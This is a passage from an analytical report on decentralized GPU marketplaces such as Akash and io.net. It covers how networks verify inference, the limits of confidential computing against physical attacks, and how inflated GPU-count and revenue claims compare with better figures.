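Allen and colleagues use the term computational integrity for assurance that an output came from the stated program and input. On Akash, customers usually supply both the model and the software, so a cheating host would have to tamper with a program while it runs. Cheating is easier on networks that sell answers from a named model, because the host chooses what to run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a host can save money, such as using a smaller model, skipping layers, shortening the input, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A host can also quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but usually lowers quality somewhat.

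Customers get different results from what is supposed to be the same model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts tests of companies serving Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, in which some matched a reference version's use of software tools only 61% to 72% of the time. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because bugs can also change a model's output. For weeks, a bug at Anthropic prevented its models from choosing the most likely words, which the company had no reason to want.

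A simple way to catch errors is to run the same job on several machines. Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing* describes such a scheme for the company's own network. The network sends each job to three randomly chosen hosts and compares the results. If two results agree and one differs, the host that returned the differing result loses its deposit.

An attacker wins the vote by controlling at least two of the three hosts. If the attacker holds a share f of a large network, the chance of controlling exactly two is 3f²(1 − f), and the chance of controlling all three is f³. The attacker's total chance of winning is therefore 3f² − 2f³.

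| Attacker's share of hosts | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.2% |

With 10% of the hosts, an attacker who always cheats loses almost nine votes for every one it wins. But that share, f, is a share of accounts, not of real GPUs, so fake hosts undermine the vote as well. If one person had controlled all the machines that io.net dropped between its second and third counts, they would have held 90% of the "verified" network and won nearly every vote.

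Crynux relies on the deposit to make cheating unprofitable, and the amounts it calculates are small. For a 10-cent job and an attacker with 90% of the hosts, about $3.50 is enough. For an attacker with 10%, the formula gives 0.3 cents, which is too low because it counts a lost deposit for every job the attacker doesn't win, including the 73% for which the network picks none of the attacker's hosts. If deposits are lost only on jobs where two honest hosts outvote a lone cheat, the deposit needs to be about 1.2 cents, which is still trivial.

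More seriously, attackers can choose when to cheat. If an attacker sees that the network has picked two of its hosts for the same job, it can return matching false answers. Otherwise it can work honestly or abandon the job, so its deposit is never at risk. A lone cheat can also wait for another host to submit an answer and copy it. Crynux acknowledges these attacks and says careful engineering can stop them, presumably through measures such as hiding who else has the job and charging hosts that drop out.

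Voting also triples the amount of computing. Crynux believes it can reduce this to double in most cases, and argues that spare GPUs would still be cheaper than a cloud. Even at double, a host would have to charge less than half the cloud's price to save the customer money. The inputs have to be public, too, which rules out most work with private data.

### Honest machines can disagree

Comparing answers works only if honest hosts produce the same one, and with AI models they often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the GPU, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model, given the same input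 1,000 times with its random choices turned off, produced 80 different answers.

One solution is to force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but an early version cut throughput by about 20%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this usually isn't necessary. Cankaya ran standard software on GPUs rented from Vast.ai and the GPU cloud RunPod. The results matched down to the last bit when runs used the same GPU model, software, number format, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and way of dividing the model among GPUs. An A100 from one company gave exactly the same output as an A100 from the other. The only real randomness came from a few routines for certain quantized models.

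A host therefore needs to record little more than its setup and the batch size at each step. But three randomly chosen hosts on a network with mixed hardware will rarely have the same setup. The network could choose three hosts with identical cards, but an attacker can more easily own a large share of that smaller pool.

The rounding errors can also help reveal whether a host is using the card it advertised, because different GPU models leave different patterns in the output. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the results of four Nvidia GPUs bit for bit. A host could in principle forge the pattern this way, though probably much too slowly to serve customers.

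### Spot checks and fingerprints

Checking a random sample of answers takes far less computation than running every job three times. If a host cheats on a share c of its answers and someone checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. A 99% chance takes 44 checks if the host cheats on one answer in ten, and about 4,600 if it cheats on one in a thousand. Sampling is much better at catching the most likely kind of cheating, where a host cheats on most of its work to save money, than a rare attack on one important answer.

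Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates rounding errors. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. These random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a checker who has the same seed and model can predict nearly every choice. In their tests more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token differs, the checker calculates how far it fell short:

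δ = (ℓ_c + T·g_c) − (ℓ_h + T·g_h)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number added to it, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The subscript c marks the checker's choice and h the host's. Rounding errors mostly matter when two tokens are nearly tied, so δ stays small. A different model produces larger gaps, which show up in the average over many tokens.

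The check requires no extra work from the host. The checker has to run the model, but processing a finished answer often takes a third to a fifth as much computing as generating one, so checking one answer in a hundred would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computing.

A checker can get an answer sooner from a fingerprint of the model's internal values. A model calculates thousands of these values, called activations, for each token. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), an earlier method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest activations from the final layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. Karvonen and colleagues instead compress the activations into a few numbers using a random formula that the host and checker share. In the hardest case they tested, their method needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC at similar accuracy.

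They tried both of their methods on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, measuring accuracy at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| What the host changed | Tokens needed, text and seed only | Tokens needed, with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized the model to 4 bits | About 100–500 | About 2–4 |
| Stored the model's working memory in 8 bits | About 1,000–5,000 | About 4–20 |
| Used the wrong seed | About 100–500 | Can't detect |
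| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand; unreliable for the largest model on mixed GPUs | Can't detect |

Fingerprints miss the last two changes because they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A host could write any text, run the real model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. This wouldn't save any computing, so a host trying to cut costs has little reason to do it, but one who wants to slip an advertisement or malicious code into the answer might. Checking the tokens against the seed would expose the substitution.

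A 1% false-alarm rate also matters if hosts can lose their deposits. A network that checked 10,000 honest hosts once each would wrongly accuse about 100 of them, so it should repeat a failed check before taking a host's deposit.

These methods need a trusted checker with a copy of the model, which *VeriLLM* describes as a return to the central authority that decentralized networks are supposed to avoid. Customers who bring their own model could do the checking themselves by briefly renting a GPU elsewhere, but those buying answers from a secret model couldn't, because they don't have a copy of it.

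Fine-tuning is harder to check because the result depends on thousands of training steps. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the service records its work in blocks and the client has some of them recalculated on protected hardware. The estimated chance of detection was 97.8% when the service had tampered with a tenth of the training data. When it had substituted another model, the chance was 79.6% or 98.0%, depending on the settings. For most of these attacks, the check can't raise false alarms because it compares hashes or the sizes of the model's parts, which rounding errors don't affect.

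### Mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted checker. The host produces a mathematical proof that it ran a particular model, and anyone can check the proof without running the model or seeing its weights. But producing the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

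Newer systems are much faster but still slow. Song reports that one of the most efficient takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a well-equipped server takes to process the same text. Song's own system proves only a random sample of the work. It took 450 seconds on one GPU to make a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. An ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. The system didn't reject any honest work in about 3.8 million test calculations.

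At the default settings, however, the sampling would let a host skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song set the threshold there because realistic shortcuts, such as swapping the model, affect most of the work. Lowering it to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. For a marketplace where customers supply open models, spot checks are much cheaper and probably good enough for most jobs.

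### The host can read the customer's data

These checks don't keep data secret. Unless the customer takes special precautions, a host can read anything in the machine's memory, including medical records, passwords and the weights of a private model. Akash acknowledges this in its draft proposal *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)*. Encrypting files and internet traffic doesn't solve the problem, because a program has to decrypt the data before working on it. Voting makes the problem worse, because three hosts then hold the data instead of one.

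Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to close this gap. The processor runs the customer's program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never receives. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs extend the protection to the graphics card and encrypt the data traveling between the card and the processor.

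Customers also need to know that the sealed area really exists, and for this they use attestation. On Akash it works as follows:

1. The customer sends the machine a random 64-byte number.
2. The hardware returns a signed report that contains the number and describes the environment that is running.
3. The customer checks the signature against certificates published by AMD, Intel or Nvidia.

The random number shows that the report is new, not a copy of an old one. Customers can also tie the report to their encrypted connection, so a host can't pass along a report from a different machine.

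Akash launched confidential computing in July 2026. Customers request it by adding one setting to the deployment file, and only hosts that advertise the feature can bid. Osuri acknowledged in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that requesting a sealed environment doesn't prove the customer got one. The launch's sample project, a small Llama model running on a GPU, did no attestation, and Akash was still building tools to include attestation in ordinary deployments. So few hosts offered the feature that customers might receive no bids.

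Akash's customer guide, *Confidential Compute*, now gives a command for requesting the signed report but still labels the whole feature experimental. Containers have to come from a public registry, where anyone can download them. A company can therefore protect data it sends to the machine later, but it can't load private software in the usual way. The containers also have to fit in memory once unpacked, and very large ones may fail to start.

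### Which GPUs support it, and what it costs

Akash's *Confidential Compute Hardware* lists Nvidia's H100, H200, B100, B200 and GB200. They need a recent AMD or Intel server processor, and some early H100s also need a firmware update. Google Cloud offers confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation-class card.

Gaming cards aren't on Akash's list, but in February the company opened early access to Homenode, which lets people rent out RTX 4090s and 5090s from home (Akash, 2026). Customers therefore lack the protection when they rent from the hosts they know least about. Professional data centers, which have reputations and contracts to lose, are much more likely to have it.

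In Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, protected data moves between the processor and the GPU at only about 4 gigabytes a second, so large models load slowly. The fast links between GPUs aren't encrypted, which is a weakness when a model is too large for one card. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts those links.

Confidential computing can slow Blackwell GPUs only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on one server with the protection on and off. Inference slowed by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with some standard setups. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%.

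Most of the avoidable slowdown came from communication between the processor and the GPU. Each instruction to start a piece of work took about 16 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without, and generating a single token can take well over 100 of them. In one test, sending the instructions one by one made each step 2.4 times slower, but bundling them together reduced the penalty to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

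### The host has the machine

Confidential computing was built for clouds, where the cloud company guards the building. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of Nvidia's system, explains that the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. Nvidia doesn't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. The system is also proprietary and so complex that outside researchers find it hard to inspect.

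In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a physical attack using a device that fits between a server's memory and its processor and records the data passing through. They built the device for less than $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000.

The recorded data is encrypted, but the same data written to the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result. The researchers matched these repetitions to recover the secret key that an Intel server uses to authenticate its attestation reports. With that key they could sign a false report for any machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer, while the work ran without protection. AMD's system was vulnerable to a related attack.

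Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to prevent physical attacks. Excluding them is reasonable for a guarded data center, but on a decentralized network the person with physical access is the host, whom the customer wanted to avoid having to trust.

The attack became public in October 2025, nine months before Akash's launch. Osuri nevertheless wrote that the encryption kept data from anyone with physical access, and the customer guide states that a host can't forge a report. Both claims are too strong, because Akash's list of supported processors includes types the researchers broke. Nobody has shown the attack on Akash, and it takes more skill than browsing a computer's memory. Confidential computing still stops a curious host or a remote hacker, but not a determined host with a soldering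 iron. It also keeps the host from noticing misuse.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, explains that attestation is meant to show what hardware and software are running, but it doesn't show who has the machine or whether anyone has tampered with it. An attestation report from a guarded data center can look just like one from a server in somebody's garage.

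The essay describes two ways to supply the missing information. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a data center would sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but Intel hadn't yet released the tools and AMD had announced nothing similar. Under a scheme called Proof of Cloud, witnesses verify that a provider has a particular machine, which is slow because every processor needs its own check.

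In the meantime, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run its protected machines or began to do so. The deployment file in Akash's sample project also accepts bids only from hosts that a specific auditor has approved.

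## How much computing power do the networks have?

The number of GPUs a network lists is a poor guide to how much computing a customer can rent, even when every GPU listed is real. Akash reported more than 1,000 GPUs in its review of 2025, but on one day in June 2026 the network had 249, of which customers were renting 119. At io.net, hosts have registered about 327,000 GPUs, but only about 6,720 pass the company's checks on a given day. Such gaps don't necessarily result from dishonesty, because the larger and smaller numbers often measure different things.

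### What the networks count

A registered GPU is one that a host has signed up, even if the host has since unplugged or sold it. A verified GPU has passed a test, usually one that the network designed and ran itself. An online GPU is connected, though not necessarily all day. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a review of the network, reports that io.net requires hosts to be connected for at least five hours a day.

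Reports of "available" GPUs on Akash Network use the word in two ways. A November 2024 copy of Akash's capacity page shows 427 "active" GPUs and 218 "available" ones, for a total of 645, so "available" there means idle. In Messari's quarterly figures for Akash, "available" capacity seems to include GPUs that customers are already renting. AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* (2026) put the number of available GPUs at 217 in May, where "available" could have either meaning. The difference matters for calculating utilization, which is the number of rented GPUs divided by the total number on offer, both rented and idle.

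A network that says how many GPUs it has "deployed" or "brought on" is often giving a running total. If it rents 500 GPUs for a year, lets them go and then rents 500 others, it can truthfully say it has deployed 1,000, although customers never had more than 500 to choose from.

Aethir uses yet another measure, the "GPU container", and has advertised more than 400,000 of them. Each is a slot that runs one customer's application, unlike a container on Akash, which is a package of software that a customer sends to a host. A single GPU can hold several Aethir containers, as when a few players share one card in cloud gaming. The number of containers is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of GPUs, and converting one into the other requires knowing how Aethir divides its machines.

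### Rated speed and usable speed

An accurate count of GPUs doesn't show how much work they can do. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a chip's nominal capacity, the speed on its datasheet, with its deliverable compute, the speed a customer gets. Some of the difference comes from the links between GPUs. Even within a single server, eight H100s exchanging data reached 87% to 93% of ideal scaling, depending on how much they sent at a time. Speed is also lost when machines overheat, break down or take on other jobs. The rest of the difference comes from hosts who exaggerate their hardware.

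Datasheets aren't enough to determine how much computing power a network has. Two H100s have the same datasheet even if one has slowed down to avoid overheating, so any formula based only on datasheets gives the same result for both. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that a network has to measure its machines while they run.

Li and colleagues tested their method on ten servers in Shanghai with eight GPUs each, a mix of Nvidia, AMD and Chinese chips. Measured against the H100, the 80 GPUs came to 59.5 units. Over a 30-day month, they could provide at most 42,840 unit-hours (59.5 × 720), and the network billed for about 33,000, or 77% of that maximum. They also cite a study of Alibaba's systems in which high demand for GPUs didn't mean that the GPUs were heavily used. For example, a customer may lease eight GPUs for a week and use them for two days.

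The data came from the network's own trial in August 2026, not an outside audit. The conversion rates are also debatable. For AMD's MI300X, the published rate and one calculated from datasheets differ by 74%. The paper treats this difference as evidence against datasheets, but its own calibration could also be wrong.

Akash's totals make no such adjustment. On November 25, 2026, Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* listed going rates for cards ranging from the H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, to the GTX 1050, an old gaming card with 2 gigabytes. Each card counts as one in the total. The page listed no going rate for the H200 or for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300, which may mean that no host was bidding with one.

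### Akash in detail

Akash's leases and payments are on a public blockchain, so outsiders can check its business more easily than its rivals'. Its capacity figures, however, still start with what hosts declare. Javed's *2025 Year in Review* claims more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed" and an average utilization of 60%. Messari's figures, which TokenPost reports, are much lower. In the first quarter of 2026 the network had an average of 334 GPUs, and customers were renting 84. Both numbers had fallen by more than half in three months.

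A later count appears in indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal research blog that quotes the data feed behind Akash's Console. The figures for the end of 2025 in this table are worked back from the percentage declines that TokenPost gives:

| Period | GPUs | Rented | Utilization | Hosts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 or earlier | 645 | 427 | 66% | 73 | Akash Network |
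| Fourth quarter of 2025 (average) | About 786 | About 197 | 25% | 63 | TokenPost |
| First quarter of 2026 (average) | 334 | 84 | 25% | 58 | TokenPost |
| June 23, 2026 | 249 | 119 | 48% | 61 | indiebuidl |

Rentals recovered somewhat by June, but the supply of GPUs kept shrinking. The June count is for a single day, and one host disconnecting an eight-GPU server would lower it by about 3%.

Messari gives a utilization rate of 33.7% for early 2026, but 84 rented GPUs out of 334 is only 25%. MEXC, a crypto exchange, repeats the 33.7% figure in its account of the same report, so it isn't a typing error at TokenPost. Most likely, somebody divided the 84 rented GPUs by the 250 idle ones, which gives 33.6%, close enough given the rounding.

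The reported rate for ordinary processors, 26.1%, is consistent with the same mistake. Customers were renting 2,420 of 11,690, or 20.7%, but dividing by the 9,270 that were idle gives 26.1%. The rates for storage and memory correctly use the total. The previous quarter's rate for processors, 17.7%, fits neither method, so this explanation is probable at best. Whatever the cause, the correct rate for GPUs is 25%.

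Akash's claim of 60% for 2025 probably describes only its best GPUs, since three-quarters of the network's GPUs had no customer by the end of that year. Overclock Labs had been using money from the community pool to pay some hosts to offer data-center hardware. Polkachu's *Prop 315* shows that from December 2024 to November 2025, customers rented the A100s in this program 62% of the time, the H100s 59% and the H200s 57%. According to the same funding request, these programs had brought more than 1,100 GPUs to Akash, a running total similar to the "1,000+" in the annual review.

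### What customers spend on Akash

Customers spent $3.15 million on Akash in 2025, up from $1.38 million in 2024. Most of the growth came early in the year. Akash's daily fees peaked at more than $13,000 in February 2025, but fourth-quarter lease revenue was $460,510, or about $5,000 a day. Lease revenue fell another 45% in the first quarter of 2026, to $253,250.

The number of new leases rose 27% that quarter, to 43,540, while revenue per new lease fell from about $13 to less than $6. Customers were starting more jobs, but smaller or cheaper ones. Revenue from new leases therefore fell, which the lease count alone would not show.

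The number of deployments, the job requests that customers post, is even less useful. Javed reports that deployments grew 466% in 2025, to 3.1 million, and attributes the growth to AI programs that rent a machine briefly for each task. But new leases grew only 2%, to about 126,000, so there were roughly 25 requests for every lease. A request that never becomes a lease uses no GPU. Javed also mentions a spam attack on the network in March 2025, which may have inflated the number of requests.

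Daodu repeats Akash's claim that spending on computing reached an all-time high in early 2026. This seems to refer to total spending since the network began, which reaches a new high with every payment. According to Javed, the total passed $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. This fits the other figures, since spending in 2024, 2025 and that quarter adds up to about $4.8 million.

### Who pays for Akash's GPUs

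Akash's supply depends heavily on its token holders. Overclock signs contracts with hosts to put certain GPUs on the marketplace. The community pool pays for them and receives what customers spend on them, minus expenses. Polkachu's *Prop 303* lists 808 GPUs, including 456 H100s, in the second round of this program, which token holders approved in November 2024. The committed cost is $10.3 million, about twice what customers had spent on Akash in total by March 2026.

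Most of these contracts ran for a year, and those for H100s ran for a little over nine months on average. Overclock warned in its next request that GPUs would leave the network as the contracts ended. The end of these contracts is probably the main reason capacity fell so sharply in early 2026, though TokenPost doesn't mention it.

The replacement program is much smaller, covering 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s for a year. Overclock dropped an earlier plan to rent 32 B200s because they were scarce and expensive. The pool was also paying for 32 workstation and gaming cards. If all 152 of these GPUs were online in June, token holders were paying for about three in five GPUs on Akash.

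The newer program did better with customers. In Polkachu's *Prop 329* (2026), Overclock reports how the 120 data-center GPUs performed:

| Month in 2026 | Utilization | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
| February | 59% | $2,297 |
| May | 72% | $4,950 |
| June (projected) | 85% | $7,500 |

The 120 GPUs cost the pool about $4,570 a day, and in February they earned half of that. By May they earned slightly more than they cost, but Overclock wanted a fee of 10% to 30% of revenue, depending on how it sold the capacity, which would have returned the pool to a small loss. The June projection would leave a profit even after a 30% fee. However, it assumes that customers rent every A100, and Overclock had an incentive to be optimistic because it was asking for a share of the revenue.

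These figures also suggest little demand for Akash's other GPUs. At 59% utilization, customers were renting about 71 of the 120. They rented an average of 84 across the entire network that quarter, which leaves about 13 rentals among the other 214 GPUs, or 6%. This estimate is rough because it compares one month with a three-month average and assumes that all 120 GPUs were already online. Even so, the subsidized data-center cards clearly accounted for most of Akash's GPU rentals.

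Half of Akash's GPUs had no takers in June, even though the industry was short of computing power. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reports that CoreWeave had a $104 billion backlog of orders in August. If customers were waiting for GPUs there while Akash's were idle, the idle ones were mostly not what those customers needed, because a gaming card in someone's house can't replace part of a cluster.

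Some listed GPUs may not be for rent at all. Nanos and colleagues requested a single H200 on Akash and waited for hours without getting one. They then tried an older AMD card and two kinds of gaming card and received no bids. One failed test doesn't mean that most of the listings are empty, but hosts that never bid are still included in the network's GPU count even though customers can't rent from them.

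### io.net: 327,000 or 6,720?

io.net has no public record of leases comparable to Akash's. Most of the company's software is closed, so outsiders depend largely on what it publishes. Own Your Mind contrasts 327,000 registered GPUs with about 6,720 that are verified and active each day, or 2% of the total. Elsewhere the same review calls all 327,000 "verified", which can't be right if only 6,720 of them pass the daily check. The smaller figure is the better guide to capacity, and it is about half of the 12,000 usable GPUs that io.net reported after the fake-GPU attack in 2024. But it isn't an independent measurement, since io.net does the verifying.

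io.net says it delivered 7.1 million compute hours in January 2025, up from 1.4 million the previous September. A GPU can deliver at most 744 hours in a 31-day month, so io.net would have needed about 9,500 GPUs running day and night to reach that total. The 6,720 GPUs in the later count could have delivered at most 5 million hours.

There are innocent explanations. io.net may have had more GPUs in early 2025 than it did a year later, or "compute hours" may include ordinary processors or idle time. Its revenue suggests that the hours included ordinary processors or idle time. io.net reported revenue of $5.7 million for the first quarter of 2025, up from $3.1 million in the previous quarter. Even if all of that revenue came from January's hours, io.net earned only 80 cents per hour. If February and March were as busy as January, the average was about 27 cents, which is plausible for gaming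 cards but very low for data-center GPUs.

io.net's revenue provides another rough check. If a typical rented GPU earned $1 an hour, $5.7 million would pay for about 2,600 GPUs running all quarter. At 50 cents, it would pay for twice as many. Either number is consistent with a few thousand working GPUs, but not with hundreds of thousands. If the revenue figure is accurate, io.net's business was several times the size of Akash's, but nobody has published an independent audit of its revenue or GPU hours.

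### Aethir and Axe Compute

There is no independent count of Aethir's containers. The closest thing to a check comes from Axe Compute, a US-listed company (ticker AGPU) that holds a large reserve of Aethir's token, ATH. Axe Compute used AI to develop cancer drugs before it moved into renting out GPUs. As a listed company, it has to publish its revenue and losses, unlike Aethir.

Quartr's *Axe Compute (AGPU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts Axe's revenue at $3.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $35,000 in the first. At an average of $2 per GPU-hour, that would equal about 730 GPUs rented continuously for the quarter. Over the first half of the year, Axe lost $17.4 million on its digital assets, more than five times its revenue from computing.

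By August, Axe had signed contracts worth more than $3 billion, including three in July that together exceed $2.8 billion. It expects to take in $696 million a year once all the contracted capacity is running, 54 times its second-quarter pace.

Axe's signed contracts are evidence of demand, but not of existing capacity. Customers had paid more than $317 million in advance for one large cluster, and Axe was using that money to buy equipment. It had also agreed with Duos Technologies on 55 megawatts of space, some of it in modular data centers. Axe was building an ordinary GPU cloud, which has little to do with pooling machines that already exist.

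The results show that the two companies are financially tied, because Axe gains or loses money as the price of Aethir's token changes. But in the results, Axe doesn't attribute any of the $3.2 million to machines on Aethir's network. Its revenue therefore can't be used to confirm any of the 400,000 containers, and adding the $3 billion to Aethir's business would be a mistake.

### Render

Render is harder to measure than the other networks. Nobody outside it appears to have published a reliable count of its GPUs, and a count would be less informative than it is elsewhere. Render's prices depend on a card's speed, so finished work is a more natural measure of its size than the number of machines. Because Render burns the tokens that customers spend, the public record of burned tokens could support an estimate of revenue, but not of how many hosts were waiting for a job.

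### The claims beside the better figures

| Network | Claim | Better figure | Date | Source of the better figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | More than 1,000 GPUs, 60% rented | 249 GPUs, 48% rented | June 23, 2026 | indiebuidl, from Akash's data feed |
| io.net | 327,000 GPUs | About 6,720 GPUs | Early 2026 | Own Your Mind; io.net did the checking |
| Aethir | More than 400,000 containers | No GPU count; Axe Compute had $3.2 million in revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | Quartr |
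| Render | No comparable claim | No reliable count | None | None |

The better figures for Akash and io.net add up to about 7,000 GPUs. Colossus, the data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 200,000 in 2025, nearly 30 times as many. Adding io.net's registered GPUs to Aethir's containers would give the opposite result, making those two networks more than three times the size of Colossus. The gap between 7,000 and 200,000 also understates Colossus's advantage in computing power, because Colossus consists of data-center GPUs on fast links, while the 7,000 include gaming cards in different countries.

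Akash is small even compared with minor GPU clouds. Pulse 2.0's *QumulusAI* reports that this little-known company earned $5.6 million from computing in the second quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with 3,088 GPUs, 12 times as many as Akash had that month.

Some jobs, however, need far less than a whole data center. DeepSeek-R1 can be served with 16 H100s, and Akash's token holders alone were paying for 24 H100s and 64 H200s in 2026.

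## What are the GPUs used for?

Nobody has a full breakdown of what customers do with these GPUs. Even Akash's public lease records don't show what a GPU was running. Allen and colleagues say it is still an open question which AI jobs suit these networks, and call for outside measurements. The best evidence comes from jobs that are recorded elsewhere. OpenRouter, a website that passes requests to competing AI services, counts the tokens each service processes, and mining pools list the machines connected to them.

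Hardware records are only indirect evidence of what customers run. In early 2026, customers on Akash were using 23.5 of the network's 646 terabytes of storage. According to TokenPost, Messari attributes this to AI inference and related tasks relying more on processors than on disks. That is plausible, but fine-tuning and mining don't need much storage either. In 2025, spending on Akash more than doubled while the number of jobs running at once fell. Akash Network takes this as a sign that customers were moving from ordinary processors to GPUs. That is probably right, but it doesn't show what customers ran on the GPUs.

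### Why one machine is usually the limit

Slow connections between machines rule out some uses. Suppose several machines train a model with 7 billion weights, each holding a full copy and working through different data. After every step they have to share their updates, one number per weight. At two bytes per number, that is 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits, which takes about 112 seconds to send over an internet line of 1 gigabit per second. Inside a server whose GPUs exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, the same transfer takes about 0.016 seconds.

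If the calculations in each step take one second, the GPUs in the server are busy almost all the time, while those connected over the internet spend 99% of their time waiting. This example is only a guide to the scale of the problem, because real systems can work during some of the waiting and often have to send more data than this.

Running inference on one machine avoids repeated large transfers. The host downloads the 14-gigabyte model once, which takes about two minutes. After that, it only receives questions and sends answers, and a 700-word answer takes up about 4 kilobytes.

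Network delay also slows inference when a single model is split across distant machines. Allen and colleagues cite a delay of about 73 milliseconds between Amazon's data centers in Virginia and northern California. One common method divides every layer of the model among several GPUs, which must exchange results about twice per layer for each token. At that delay, a model with 80 layers would need about 160 exchanges, or nearly 12 seconds, per token. Giving each machine a block of consecutive layers requires far fewer exchanges, but each token must still pass through every machine in turn.

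The practical limit is therefore the memory of one machine, or of a few machines in the same building. The 7-billion-weight model fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model ten times as large needs 140 gigabytes at the same precision, which is too much for one H100 but fits easily on a server with eight. A thousand homes with one gaming card each can run a thousand copies of a small model, but they can't easily pool their memory to run a large one.

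### Rendering

Rendering is the only use where it's clear what hosts are doing, because the graphics side of Render accepts no other jobs. The amount of rendering is still hard to judge, because the number of tokens Render burns doesn't by itself separate spending on films from spending on AI work. Counting frames wouldn't measure it either, since a simple frame may take seconds and a detailed one an hour. Aethir's cloud gaming is similarly hard to measure, because the number of containers doesn't show how many hours people played. Unlike rendering, gaming also needs a GPU near the user.

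### Inference and AkashML

Overclock Labs launched AkashML, a service that runs open models for customers, in late 2025. Customers send text to a model and pay by the token, without renting a GPU or choosing a host. Murty's launch announcement, *AkashML*, listed three models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Developers who already use OpenAI can switch by changing one line of code.

AkashML joined OpenRouter in the first quarter of 2026 and was soon processing 1.7 billion tokens a day there, according to Javed. That is about 20,000 a second. At launch, AkashML charged $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Llama 3.3 70B. At those prices, 1.7 billion tokens a day would bring in only about $310 a day if four-fifths of them were input.

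The volume then grew quickly. AMBCrypto reported almost 120 billion tokens for April and a record 6.58 billion in 24 hours in May. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a tracker built on OpenRouter's public data, puts AkashML at 26.1 billion tokens on August 26. OpenRouter's total traffic grew at a similar pace. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) puts it at 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times the January level. The start-of-year total in the table below comes from the same article. The middle figure comes from Asplund's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026), and the last is the sum of Vantage's provider counts.

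| Date in 2026 | AkashML, tokens a day | All of OpenRouter, tokens a day | AkashML's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.7 billion | About 1 trillion in January | At most about 0.17% |
| May (record day) | 6.58 billion | More than 3 trillion by June | About 0.2% |
| August 26 | 26.1 billion | 18.4 trillion | 0.14% |

AkashML's traffic rose about fifteenfold, but its share hardly changed. Javed had noted that AkashML was ahead of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, in daily tokens on OpenRouter. By late August Cloudflare was ahead, with 31.1 billion tokens a day. On November 27 AkashML wasn't among the 15 busiest providers listed by Vantage, each of which processed more than 600 billion tokens a day.

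Vantage estimates AkashML's sales on OpenRouter at $11,500 for that day in August. According to its *Methodology*, Vantage multiplies OpenRouter's token counts by list prices and ignores discounts for text that a provider has already processed, so the estimate may be too high.

The same table lists io.net with 2.5 billion tokens and $307. io.net had reported revenue of about $63,000 a day in early 2025, so it is much more likely that almost none of its business passes through OpenRouter than that its business has collapsed. Customers who rent a GPU from io.net and run a model on it are also doing inference, but no public count includes those tokens.

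### Does AkashML run on Akash's hosts?

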